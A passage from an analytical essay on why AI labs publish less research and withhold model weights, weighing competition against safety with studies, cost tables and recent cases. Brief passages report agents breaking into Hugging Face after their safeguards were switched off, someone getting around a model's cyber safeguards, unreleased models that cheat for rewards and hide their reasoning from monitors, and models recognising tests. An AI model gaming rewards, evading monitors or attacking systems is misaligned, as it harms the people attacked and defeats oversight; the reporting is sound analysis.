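A simplified calculation puts the main gain and the main cost side by side. The gain is the pay discount that researchers accept in return for permission to publish. The cost depends on how much longer the lab could have kept its methods to itself:

cost of publishing = extra profit per month from the methods × (months a secret would last − months rivals need after reading the paper)

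The figures below are invented. The lab starts with a research payroll of $40 million and a discount of 20%. Its new methods earn an extra $2 million a month, a secret lasts 12 months, and rivals need 9 months to copy a published method.

| Situation | Pay saved | Cost of publishing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $8 million | $6 million | +$2 million |
| Methods earn five times as much | $8 million | $30 million | −$22 million |
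| Rivals copy in one month | $8 million | $22 million | −$14 million |
| Research payroll is four times as large | $32 million | $6 million | +$26 million |
| All three changes | $32 million | $110 million | −$78 million |
| All three, but secrets leak after two months | $32 million | $10 million | +$22 million |

A company has more reason to keep its research secret when its product is more valuable or rivals can copy its work faster, and more reason to publish when staff cost more. But fast copying doesn't always make secrecy worthwhile. If rivals can hire a lab's staff or rediscover its methods within two months anyway, the lab gives up little by publishing. Arora and colleagues quote a former Bell Labs researcher on how the pace of research had changed. Xerography, invented in 1937, attracted so little interest that Xerox could patent a range of related techniques around 1950. After IBM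 scientists announced high-temperature superconductivity in 1987, other groups made important discoveries of their own within weeks.

The effect of staff bargaining power is harder to predict than the table suggests. A researcher whom several labs want may get permission to publish without accepting lower pay, because the lab wants to keep them. Or the researcher may give up publishing for more money, as some of the scientists in *The Price of Silence* would have done.

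Each explanation makes a prediction that evidence on the labs could contradict.

| Explanation | Prediction as an AI lab's product gains value | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals use the results | Papers on methods close to the product fall first and most, and delays before publication grow | Papers on safety or biology fall just as fast |
| Researchers want to publish | Labs that tighten their rules pay more, or lose more of their best-known researchers, than labs that don't | Pay and departures stay the same after a ban |
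| Research helps a lab understand others' work | Research staff keep growing while papers fall | A lab cuts its research and still adopts new methods as quickly as its rivals |
| Taking part gives access to others' knowledge | Papers continue longest in fields where outsiders lead | A lab goes silent in those fields and keeps its access |
| Papers signal ability | Labs publish methods while they lack revenue, then switch to reports of scores | Labs with large sales explain their methods as fully as new ones |
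| Publishing blocks patents | Labs disclose more when rivals file more patents | Disclosure falls as rivals' filings rise |

Paper counts can test only part of this. A lab might publish fewer papers because rivals copy quickly or because it has moved its researchers onto products, and the count would fall either way. Data on pay, departures and the delay between a discovery and its publication would help separate those causes, but labs rarely disclose it. The subject of each paper is public, so the prediction about methods close to the product is the easiest to check.

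## How much less do the leading labs publish, and why?

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion weights, and listed the sources of its training text with the share of each. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither. The leading American labs clearly disclose less about their main models than they once did. It is harder to tell whether they also publish fewer papers, because researchers count company papers in different ways and most of the data end before 2025.

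### How much AI research comes from companies?

Estimates of industry's share of AI papers run from 0.1% to over 45%. The highest comes from *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026), which counts a conference paper if any of its authors works in industry. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 32%, up from 27% around 2000. It defines industry as every employer other than a college or university, which includes non-profit institutes.

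In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) instead counted papers whose acknowledgements name a company as a funder. These made up 9% of papers at ten leading conferences in 2022. Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis used the narrowest test, counting only papers led by one of 317 highly valued AI startups. They found 950 in 2025, out of 919,486 AI papers worldwide, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*.

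These figures can all be right. A paper by a Google intern and four professors counts towards the 45%, but Gnewuch and Ruas count it only if the authors acknowledge funding from Google.

Company involvement in conference papers seems to have peaked. Gnewuch and Ruas found company funding in 0.6% of papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Their data leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and stop in the year ChatGPT appeared. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) cover NeurIPS and four other conferences from 2014 to 2024 in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which of 56,800 papers had an industry author, and found its answers reliable when they checked a sample by hand. The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably.

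Coakley and colleagues infer from companies' falling share of papers that companies now publish fewer. But their share can fall while their output rises, because the total has grown. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. For example, if companies helped write 30% of 8,000 papers one year and 24% of 12,000 a few years later (these figures are invented), their share would fall by a fifth while their output rose from 2,400 papers to 2,880.

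Companies may also have moved some of their work out of conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas note that OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mistral mostly publish through their own channels, and suspect that the big technology companies increasingly do the same. Of company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding, and companies that get that much attention have less need of conferences to be noticed.

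### Startups that publish nothing

In a July 2026 preprint (a paper posted before peer review), Loisel and his co-authors studied 317 AI startups worth at least $1 billion and found that 166 had led no research papers between 1998 and 2025. Sixteen companies accounted for 60% of the papers and 92% of the citations. OpenAI had 39% of the citations, followed by Megvii, a Chinese maker of facial-recognition software, with 27%. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight of its researchers had written five or more papers.

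The preprint is weak evidence that labs have become more secretive. It adds up 28 years of papers, so it can't show a decline. Its title describes the companies as unicorns, or privately held startups, which excludes Google and Meta, two of the largest corporate publishers of AI research. Many of the 166 probably build applications on other companies' models and never had research to report. Loisel and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss work whose authors didn't disclose their affiliation. A count of papers probably also misses much of what companies post on their own websites.

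They found almost no correlation between a startup's valuation and the number of papers it had led (0.017, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). With 317 companies, chance alone could move that figure by about 0.11 either way, so any straight-line relationship is weak at best. Herald Business reports that the team concluded investors pay virtually no attention to a company's academic record. The correlation doesn't quite support that, because a paper may help an unknown startup raise its first money and matter much less once the company is worth billions and has sales to show.

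### What happens when researchers join companies?

Akcigit and colleagues linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to government employment records covering two decades. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Combined with industry's share of papers, these figures suggest that the average university researcher wrote roughly 2.5 times as many papers as the average industry researcher at the start of the period and roughly 4.5 times as many by the end.

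That comparison exaggerates the difference between people who are still doing research, because the sample can include anyone who has written an AI paper, even a graduate who now writes ordinary software for a bank. Akcigit and colleagues therefore also followed individuals who left universities for good. After the move, these people wrote 65% fewer papers per year and received 530% more patents. Patents rose from a low base, since the chance of patenting anything increased by only six percentage points. Their earnings rose by 63% relative to those of similar researchers who changed jobs within academia.

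Miserocchi and colleagues reached a similar result with different data. They matched conference papers to the online job profiles of about 150,000 computer scientists worldwide. Five years after joining Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft, researchers published about 57% fewer papers than those who had taken tenure-track university posts. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year as a result, and nearly 2,000 in other areas of computer science. They are cautious about this estimate because people who joined these companies had published unusually fast just before the move. If these researchers were working harder to impress recruiters, some of the later drop would have happened anyway.

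Neither study shows that the labs tightened their publication rules. A company that hires many more researchers can publish more papers in total even if each researcher writes fewer. Researchers who want to stop writing papers may also choose industry for that reason. The studies provide little evidence about the current labs because Akcigit and colleagues' earnings records end in 2021, Miserocchi and colleagues' job histories end in 2023, and the six companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

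### Less about models, more about experiments

In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 models on Epoch AI's list of notable models without their training code and only four with open-source code, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the number of weights, the amount of training data and the length of training for several of their most demanding models.

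The labs that spend the most on training no longer report their models' sizes, which distorts what outsiders can learn about the whole field. The largest models of known size have stayed near one trillion weights for three years, but that doesn't show whether the unreported ones stopped growing. The computing power used in training, which Epoch can estimate without the developer's help, has kept rising.

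Epoch chooses the models by hand for their performance, historical importance or citations, so the 95 are not a random sample. OpenAI and Google made 31 of them, so two companies' policies account for nearly a third of the list. Even so, the sizes and training times missing for particular models would still be missing if Epoch had chosen a different list.

Conference papers, by contrast, have become more open. Coakley and colleagues checked each experimental paper for seven things that would help another team repeat the work, such as open code, open data and a description of the hardware. In 2014, 8% of papers had at least five of the seven. By 2024, 43% did. The share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The improvement began before conferences introduced checklists for this information, and it did not speed up overall afterwards.

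Coakley and colleagues convert this into an estimate of how many papers other researchers could reproduce:

share reproducible = 0.86 × share with open code and data + 0.33 × share with open data only

For 2024 that gives 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27%, or 64%, compared with 28% for 2014. The two multipliers come from an earlier study in which a team reproduced six of seven papers with code and data, and five of 15 with data alone. Six successes in seven attempts are consistent with a true rate between about 49% and 97%, so the 64% total is only a rough guide. The measure also counts a paper as sharing code if it mentions a link to the code, whether or not the code works.

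Company papers have also become better documented. Until 2017, university papers tended to document their experiments better, but since 2018 papers with an industry author have more often done so. Coakley and colleagues plausibly suggest that companies may increasingly withhold work close to their products and publish papers that no longer give them an advantage. Researchers are free to document those papers thoroughly.

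The better documentation is therefore in conference papers, while the growing secrecy is in companies' reports on their own models. A company's conference paper may compare two ways of classifying medical images and include everything needed to repeat the comparison. Its technical report on its flagship model doesn't go to the conference, so it can omit the model's size, data and training method without affecting Coakley and colleagues' figures.

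### The decisions to say less

OpenAI's founders discussed becoming less open long before they did. In the January 2016 email, Ilya Sutskever expected less openness as AI advanced, but he thought that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term because it helped with recruitment. Openness was useful to a new lab that had to compete with Google for staff, but it could become less useful later.

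OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published in March 2023, ran to about a hundred pages, most of them on test results, safety work and the model's limitations. It left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. OpenAI said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

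Sutskever told The Verge at the time that competition was the more pressing of the two reasons, though he expected safety to become more important. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. His ranking is useful because he had little to gain from putting competition ahead of safety, which would have been the more flattering explanation.

Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer. It had inherited the habits of DeepMind and Google Brain, the two research laboratories that Google merged to form it in April 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had made it harder to release papers. Papers on generative AI that it considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should come out at all. One current researcher said they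 could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper now. The report may overstate how strictly managers applied the rules, because it relies on people who chose to speak to a newspaper, some of whom had left the company. Google DeepMind continued to publish many papers.

Delaying publication is a compromise between publishing immediately and secrecy, and the cost calculation in the previous section helps explain why a lab might choose it. Suppose again that a method earns an extra $2 million a month and would stay secret for 12 months if the lab published nothing. Publishing costs the lab $2 million for each month of secrecy it gives up.

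| Months rivals need to copy a published method | Cost of publishing at once | Cost of publishing after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | $6 million | 0 |
| 3 | $18 million | $6 million |
| 1 | $22 million | $10 million |

If rivals are slow, a six-month delay removes the whole cost of publishing, and the researchers still get their paper. The delay removes only a little over half of the cost if rivals are fast. For example, if a method earned $10 million a month and rivals needed only one month to copy it, publishing after six months would still cost the lab $50 million, and it might prefer not to publish at all. The researchers also risk another group publishing the same idea first during the delay.

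### What the labs still publish

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a lot about safety, usually on their own websites. Much of Anthropic's work is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. In May 2024 the company reported finding millions of recognisable concepts in the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, including cities and types of software bug. It explained the technique in enough detail for others to try it on open models, but didn't disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

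Even a lab that guards its methods has good reason to publish such work. It shows how to examine a model, which helps a rival much less than a training recipe would. If another developer adopts the technique and avoids an accident, Anthropic benefits too, because an accident at one company could bring regulation or public hostility for all of them. Safety papers also reassure customers and governments and attract researchers who care about safety. The argument is weaker for research that makes a model both safer and more useful, since a better way of training a model to follow instructions also makes a better product.

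OpenAI's largest recent release of research is in mathematics. The Next Web reported that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts let mathematicians judge what the model can do, and some may be valuable in themselves, but a proof doesn't reveal how OpenAI trained the model that wrote it.

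The release also makes it harder to measure openness by counting papers. The 722 manuscripts equal about three quarters of the number of papers that the 317 startups in Loisel and colleagues' sample led in total in 2025. If manuscripts like these enter the databases, OpenAI could appear to have become one of the most open companies in the field without disclosing anything more about its models.

Chinese developers' technical reports are closer to what OpenAI published in 2020. DeepSeek's report on V3, from December 2024, gave the number of weights (671 billion), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing time (about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia chips). It also explained the engineering that kept the cost down. The paper on R1, the reasoning model that followed, described how DeepSeek had rewarded the model for correct answers and included a section on approaches that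 had failed. The paper later passed peer review at *Nature*. DeepSeek did not release its training data, so no one can rebuild the models exactly from these reports.

A paper's section on failures is especially useful to rivals because it helps them avoid repeating expensive mistakes. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business site 36Kr in 2024 that the company lost nothing by publishing papers, and that engineers found it rewarding when others followed their work. That view was easier to hold while his hedge fund was paying for the research and DeepSeek had few sales to lose. A company preparing to list on the stock market may see it differently.

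### What outside evaluators may publish

Some information about closed models comes from organisations that test them before release. These testers depend on the developer for early access, which gives the developer influence over what they report. When the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. In October 2026 Reuters reported that AI labs were seeking control over what outside evaluators publish.

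Some limits on what evaluators publish are reasonable, because an evaluator may see a model's hidden reasoning, which rivals could use for distillation, or learn of a security flaw that the developer hasn't fixed yet. But a developer that can veto a whole report can also suppress an embarrassing result, and readers can't tell why something is missing. A narrower arrangement would let the developer remove specified technical secrets within a fixed time, and let the evaluator publish its conclusions and say how much the developer had removed. METR did at least disclose that OpenAI had a say in the text.

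### How the record compares with the reasons for publishing

The best-supported reason labs publish less is that rivals use what they publish. OpenAI cited competition as a reason in the GPT-4 report, and Google DeepMind's reported publication delay applies to generative AI, the field closest to its main product. Labs still publish interpretability research and mathematical proofs, which fits this explanation because neither gives rivals much help in training a competing model.

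One result from Miserocchi and colleagues seems to conflict with the idea that companies mainly withhold work close to their products. Among researchers who moved to the six big companies, output of AI papers fell by about 46% relative to their university peers, but output of other computer science papers fell by about 65%. The companies were probably moving people into AI at the time, which would reduce papers on everything else. Most of the papers also came before language models were a large business, when AI research was further from anything these companies sold. The same comparison for people hired since 2023 would be a much better test.

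Sutskever's point about recruitment has some independent support. Miserocchi and colleagues used the records of ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes reviewers' scores and even the papers it rejects. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, they compared those accepted with those rejected, weighting the rejected group to resemble the accepted one in scores, background and career history. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about three percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Publishing therefore helps researchers in the job market, and a young researcher who joins a lab that forbids it gives up part of that benefit.

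The companies can afford to compensate researchers for publishing less. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, up from $595,000 in 2001, while the top 1% in universities went from $301,000 to $392,000 (all in 2015 dollars). These figures don't show how much of the difference is compensation for publishing less, because a company would also pay more for someone whose work had become more profitable. Separating the two would require comparing offers made to the same person by labs with strict and lenient publication rules, as Stern did with biologists.

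The theory that companies publish to stay in touch with outside researchers explains less than it once did. The ICLR results show that companies can hire those researchers instead. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers cite other company-funded papers slightly more than other papers do, which suggests that companies increasingly look to each other for ideas. They have less reason to trade results with universities if the knowledge they want is in a competitor's unpublished work.

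Companies also don't seem to be publishing more to block patents. Industry's share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95% over the two decades that Akcigit and colleagues studied. If labs feared those patents, we would expect them to describe their training methods in more detail to keep them free for everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have instead become less specific, perhaps because a patent on a training method is too hard to enforce to be much of a threat.

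## How far do safety concerns explain withheld weights and papers?

Companies that withhold weights usually cite competition and safety, the same two reasons OpenAI gave for its sparse GPT-4 report. Both are reasons to withhold the weights of the strongest model available, so a developer's decision about that model can't show which mattered more. Its decisions about older models, and its decisions when caution costs it sales, are better evidence.

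### The safety case

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) argues that releasing weights is risky because the developer can no longer recall the model, keep its safeguards in place or monitor its use. It adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Accidents are a concern too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can weaken an open model's safeguards without noticing when it trains the model further on ordinary data. A flaw in a popular model also passes into the products that depend on it, and the developer can't make anyone install a corrected version. The framework is notable partly because Z.ai, which releases the weights of its flagship model, wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI. It advises developers to set stricter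 limits for open models than for closed ones, because released weights lack an API's filters and monitoring.

Tse and colleagues also narrow the case for withholding weights. They argue that the danger comes mainly from well-funded attackers, because the largest models need so much computing power to run and adapt. They exclude loss of control, meaning AI that acts against its operators, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse.

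One way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the danger from models and other technology that people already have. A weak model adds almost nothing when stronger ones are freely available. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the chance of a serious attack by 5% over the level just before it (an invented figure), the chance would end up 63% higher, though every developer could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference. The company with the best model would add the most marginal risk by releasing it, and would also lose the most sales.

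Developers can reduce the danger before release. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models trained without harmful material resisted later tampering ten times as well as models with defences added after training, though filtering the data can also remove useful knowledge. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it dangerous and reported that the modified versions stayed below the level its safety policy calls High. Researchers still can't reliably measure how well such protections hold up against real attackers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the problem as a shared international interest, since a released model crosses borders immediately.

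### The case for release

Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an otherwise identical closed one. But in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that the estimates of harm are too uncertain to justify restricting such a widely useful technology. He also points out that others besides the developer can prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can fix software, and suppliers can check who buys the ingredients of a weapon, whichever model the attacker used.

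Brooks wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. Eleven months later, the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first fully autonomous attack using ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. That report undermines Brooks's claim about attackers more than his claim that open models add little to the danger.

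Brooks's argument about power has held up better. If the best models stay behind paywalls, everyone who needs one depends on a few companies and can't inspect it, adapt it or keep it, a situation he calls "digital feudalism". He admits that openness would only partly solve this, because few companies can afford to train frontier models and those that do may attach commercial conditions to them, as Meta, Moonshot and Mistral have since done.

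Outsiders can also examine an open model more thoroughly. They can check a developer's claims, test the model with the same tools an attacker would use, and study its internal workings, which an API hides. Finding a flaw helps only users who then install a fix.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the July 2026 open letter supporting open weights. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said Anthropic had never sought a ban, but he wanted safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. He disputed the letter's claim that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Where attackers have a strong advantage, he thought open access was at least as likely to help them more, according to Help Net Security's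 *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). OpenAI was not among the letter's first 25 signatories but had signed it by the time Amodei responded.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers government restrictions a greater danger than open models. In its article, the institute cites the July attack on Hugging Face but wrongly blames Claude for it.

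### What the Hugging Face case shows

OpenAI had switched off the safeguards of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's staff needed a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, including real attack commands and malicious code. Closed models blocked the requests because their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). With the open-weight GLM-5.2 running on Hugging Face's own machines, the staff did in hours what would usually have taken days. The attack data and stolen credentials also stayed in house.

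This is good evidence that defenders need a capable model under their own control, but weaker evidence that developers should release their best models. Forlini describes GLM-5.2 as comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and stronger closed models already existed. A closed developer could have solved part of the problem by approving known security teams in advance, though the teams' data would still have gone to an outside company.

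David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American developers shouldn't limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle freely. Hugging Face was more cautious and said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf later acknowledged that the qualities that make open models useful to defenders can also help attackers, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

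### The first test, GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a passage in fluent English. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) warned that people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 but withheld the full model's weights, the training data, and the training code.

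OpenAI instead released the model in stages: a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between stages it looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers. A Cornell team found that readers rated text from the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought the detector was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

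OpenAI reported in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This doesn't show whether the original fear was exaggerated, because OpenAI could not know what would have happened if it had released everything in February, and much of the misuse it feared would have been hard to detect.

Withholding the model also delayed others only briefly. In August 2019 two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, which they had built from OpenAI's paper with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By November, releasing the full GPT-2 therefore added little risk. OpenAI's decisions fit a safety motive fairly well, since it had no product based on GPT-2 and gave the model away once the added risk was small. The warning attracted attention, and some critics suspected a publicity stunt, but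 a wish for publicity doesn't explain why OpenAI went on to study misuse for nine months.

### Astra, Mythos and the models nobody can buy

OpenAI's current safety policy sets capability levels at which the company must add protections. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as its first Critical model.

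OpenAI still started selling Astra two days later. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities. OpenAI had restricted the use it considered dangerous while selling access for other uses. In November it made the restricted ability a separate product, GPT-6 Cyber, for vetted customers.

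Anthropic similarly sells its Fable models to anyone but restricts Mythos, its most capable models for cybersecurity, to selected users. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Restricted access can also be profitable. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the Mythos preview costs $125 per million output tokens, more than three times the $40 Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2.

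The government imposed or requested some of these limits. Forlini reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone reportedly got around Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards.

By November the argument inside the labs had spread beyond weights. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees doubted their companies could safely release their strongest internal models in any form. The sources described models that cheat to earn rewards in training and hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, and others wanted to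 stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

The sources were anonymous, and Mills doesn't say what proportion of staff "many" represents. But employees of AI companies usually own or stand to receive company stock, so they have little financial reason to say that their employer's best product is unsellable. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed work on a recent model to improve security.

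One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models for internal use and sell outsiders only limited products for business, science or mathematics. As Anthropic's reply points out, a model that deceives its testers may be dangerous inside the company too. Researchers gave the same warning, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. The company would also still benefit from the model. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. If only a few companies could use such models, Brooks's worry about power would be more serious than it was when the dispute concerned weights.

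### Does the safety case apply to papers?

The safety argument for withholding weights applies less well to training recipes. A published recipe is as hard to withdraw as a set of weights, but a lone attacker can do little with it, because using it takes a large budget and a skilled team. Gokaslan and Cohen could copy GPT-2 for $50,000, but a frontier model today costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Detailed instructions for a cyberattack or a pathogen are a clearer danger, and labs have good reason to keep those out of their test reports.

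Anthropic gave a broader reason in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), saying that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. This is a real safety argument if faster progress leaves less time to make models safe. But it is hard to distinguish from a wish to keep a lead, because a company with either motive would withhold the same papers, and Anthropic has continued to build more capable models.

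Safety concerns explain some omissions poorly. A lab that describes a model's dangerous abilities in detail but won't say how many weights it has is withholding the less dangerous information. The number of weights mostly helps competitors estimate costs and choose a design. Competition explains such omissions better, and in 2023 Sutskever ranked it above safety as a reason for withholding details.

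### Tests of the stated motives

A company worried only about misuse would have no reason to withhold a model weaker than those anyone can already download. It would also publish what it learns about safety, including embarrassing results, and sometimes give up sales. A company that cares only about profit would keep old models private unless releasing them attracted customers, publish flattering safety results, and withhold only what is more profitable to keep private. For a developer that releases its models by default, the test is whether it ever withholds one that does badly on safety tests.

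| Developer | Old or weaker models | Safety findings | Caution at a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Released GPT-2 and gpt-oss, not GPT-3 or GPT-4 | Many, including an incident report | Delayed gpt-oss, limited Astra's cyber tools |
| Anthropic | Released none | Many, including interpretability research | Held back the first Claude, restricted Mythos |
| Meta | Released Llama and Muse Spark 1.2 | None published for Llama 4 under its own safety framework | Delayed its largest Llama 4 model, for disputed reasons |
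| Mistral | Released most | Refusal rates for Large 4 | No clear case |
| DeepSeek | Released its main models | Some tests in the published R1 paper | No clear case |
| Moonshot | Released its main models | Cyber test scores | Left cyber data out of training |
| Z.ai | Released its main models | Helped write a risk framework | No clear case |

The danger of misuse is weakest as a reason for withholding old models, because better ones are free to download. Free models overtook GPT-3 years ago, but OpenAI still hasn't released its weights. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists, so it could release the early ones. Developers may have other reasons to withhold old models, which may share weaknesses with current ones or reveal copyrighted training text that could lead to lawsuits.

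Developers have a better record on safety findings. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) worked with the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment and published its own findings on 26 August. The episode was embarrassing, but OpenAI could not have kept it quiet because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. Practice varies widely among open developers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found that Meta had released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral had by then published only a scheme for filtering requests. Users of open models can partly make up for this by running their own tests, but only after release.

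The best test of a closed developer's safety concerns is whether it acts on them at a loss, because it gives up nothing by withholding weights. Anthropic says it finished training the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company, while Claude went on sale the following March. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. These decisions probably cost the companies a lot of money. But they also protected them from lawsuits and bad publicity, and OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra on sale by late November 2026.

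Delays by developers of open models are harder to interpret. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025, citing safety, and released it a few weeks later. According to Brooks, OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was weaker than its best closed ones. A weaker model is also a smaller commercial threat. Meta cited "novel safety concerns" when it suggested that it might keep future models closed, but its largest Llama 4 model had also reportedly performed below expectations. Moonshot's decision to leave out cyber data is a clearer precaution because it made the product less capable.

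Özcan and colleagues contrast Anthropic with DeepSeek to show how much standards differ. In 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher on combined benchmarks, was free to download. Anthropic sold Opus 4 with extra safeguards and has never released the weights of any model, so Özcan and colleagues are not quite right to say it withheld the model for safety reasons. General benchmarks are also weak evidence of how much a model could help with weapons. But if the two models were similarly dangerous, at least one developer had misjudged the risk, and customers had no common standard for telling which one.

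### Release by tiers

Özcan and colleagues of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that openness should depend on demonstrated risk. Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank, a large health database, vets scientists before giving them access to its data. Other users could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated system that never exposes the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

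AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would set the thresholds for release, but measuring models against them is difficult. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. Weights shared only with vetted users can also leak, as those of the first Llama did. And a threshold that one country enforces has little effect if a developer elsewhere releases an equally capable model, because releasing similar models then adds less risk.

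Brooks would put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a model. He would allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce. But he also suggests that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release, with the results sent to official institutes, and a written explanation of the decision. The two proposals could therefore use much of the same testing. They would lead to different decisions when the results were inconclusive, which is likely to be common for the strongest models.

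OpenAI sorts access to Astra by risk, with one version for the public and another for vetted users. It has not published a schedule for releasing a model's weights once better models are freely available. It released GPT-2's full weights nine months after announcing the model, and has not released the weights of a flagship model since.

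## How do American and European rules affect the choice?

OpenAI and Anthropic set most of the limits on their strongest models themselves, but governments also influence what developers release. A law that spares open models some paperwork makes it easier to publish weights, while liability makes it riskier, because a developer could face a lawsuit over a copy that a stranger has modified. Compulsory testing delays every release, but it matters more for open models because nobody can recall them. Governments can also forbid a release.

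### The European exemption and where it ends

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for any developer that offers a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, in the EU. These duties took effect in August 2025. Article 53 lifts some of them for a model with a free and open-source licence, if the developer also publishes the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model.

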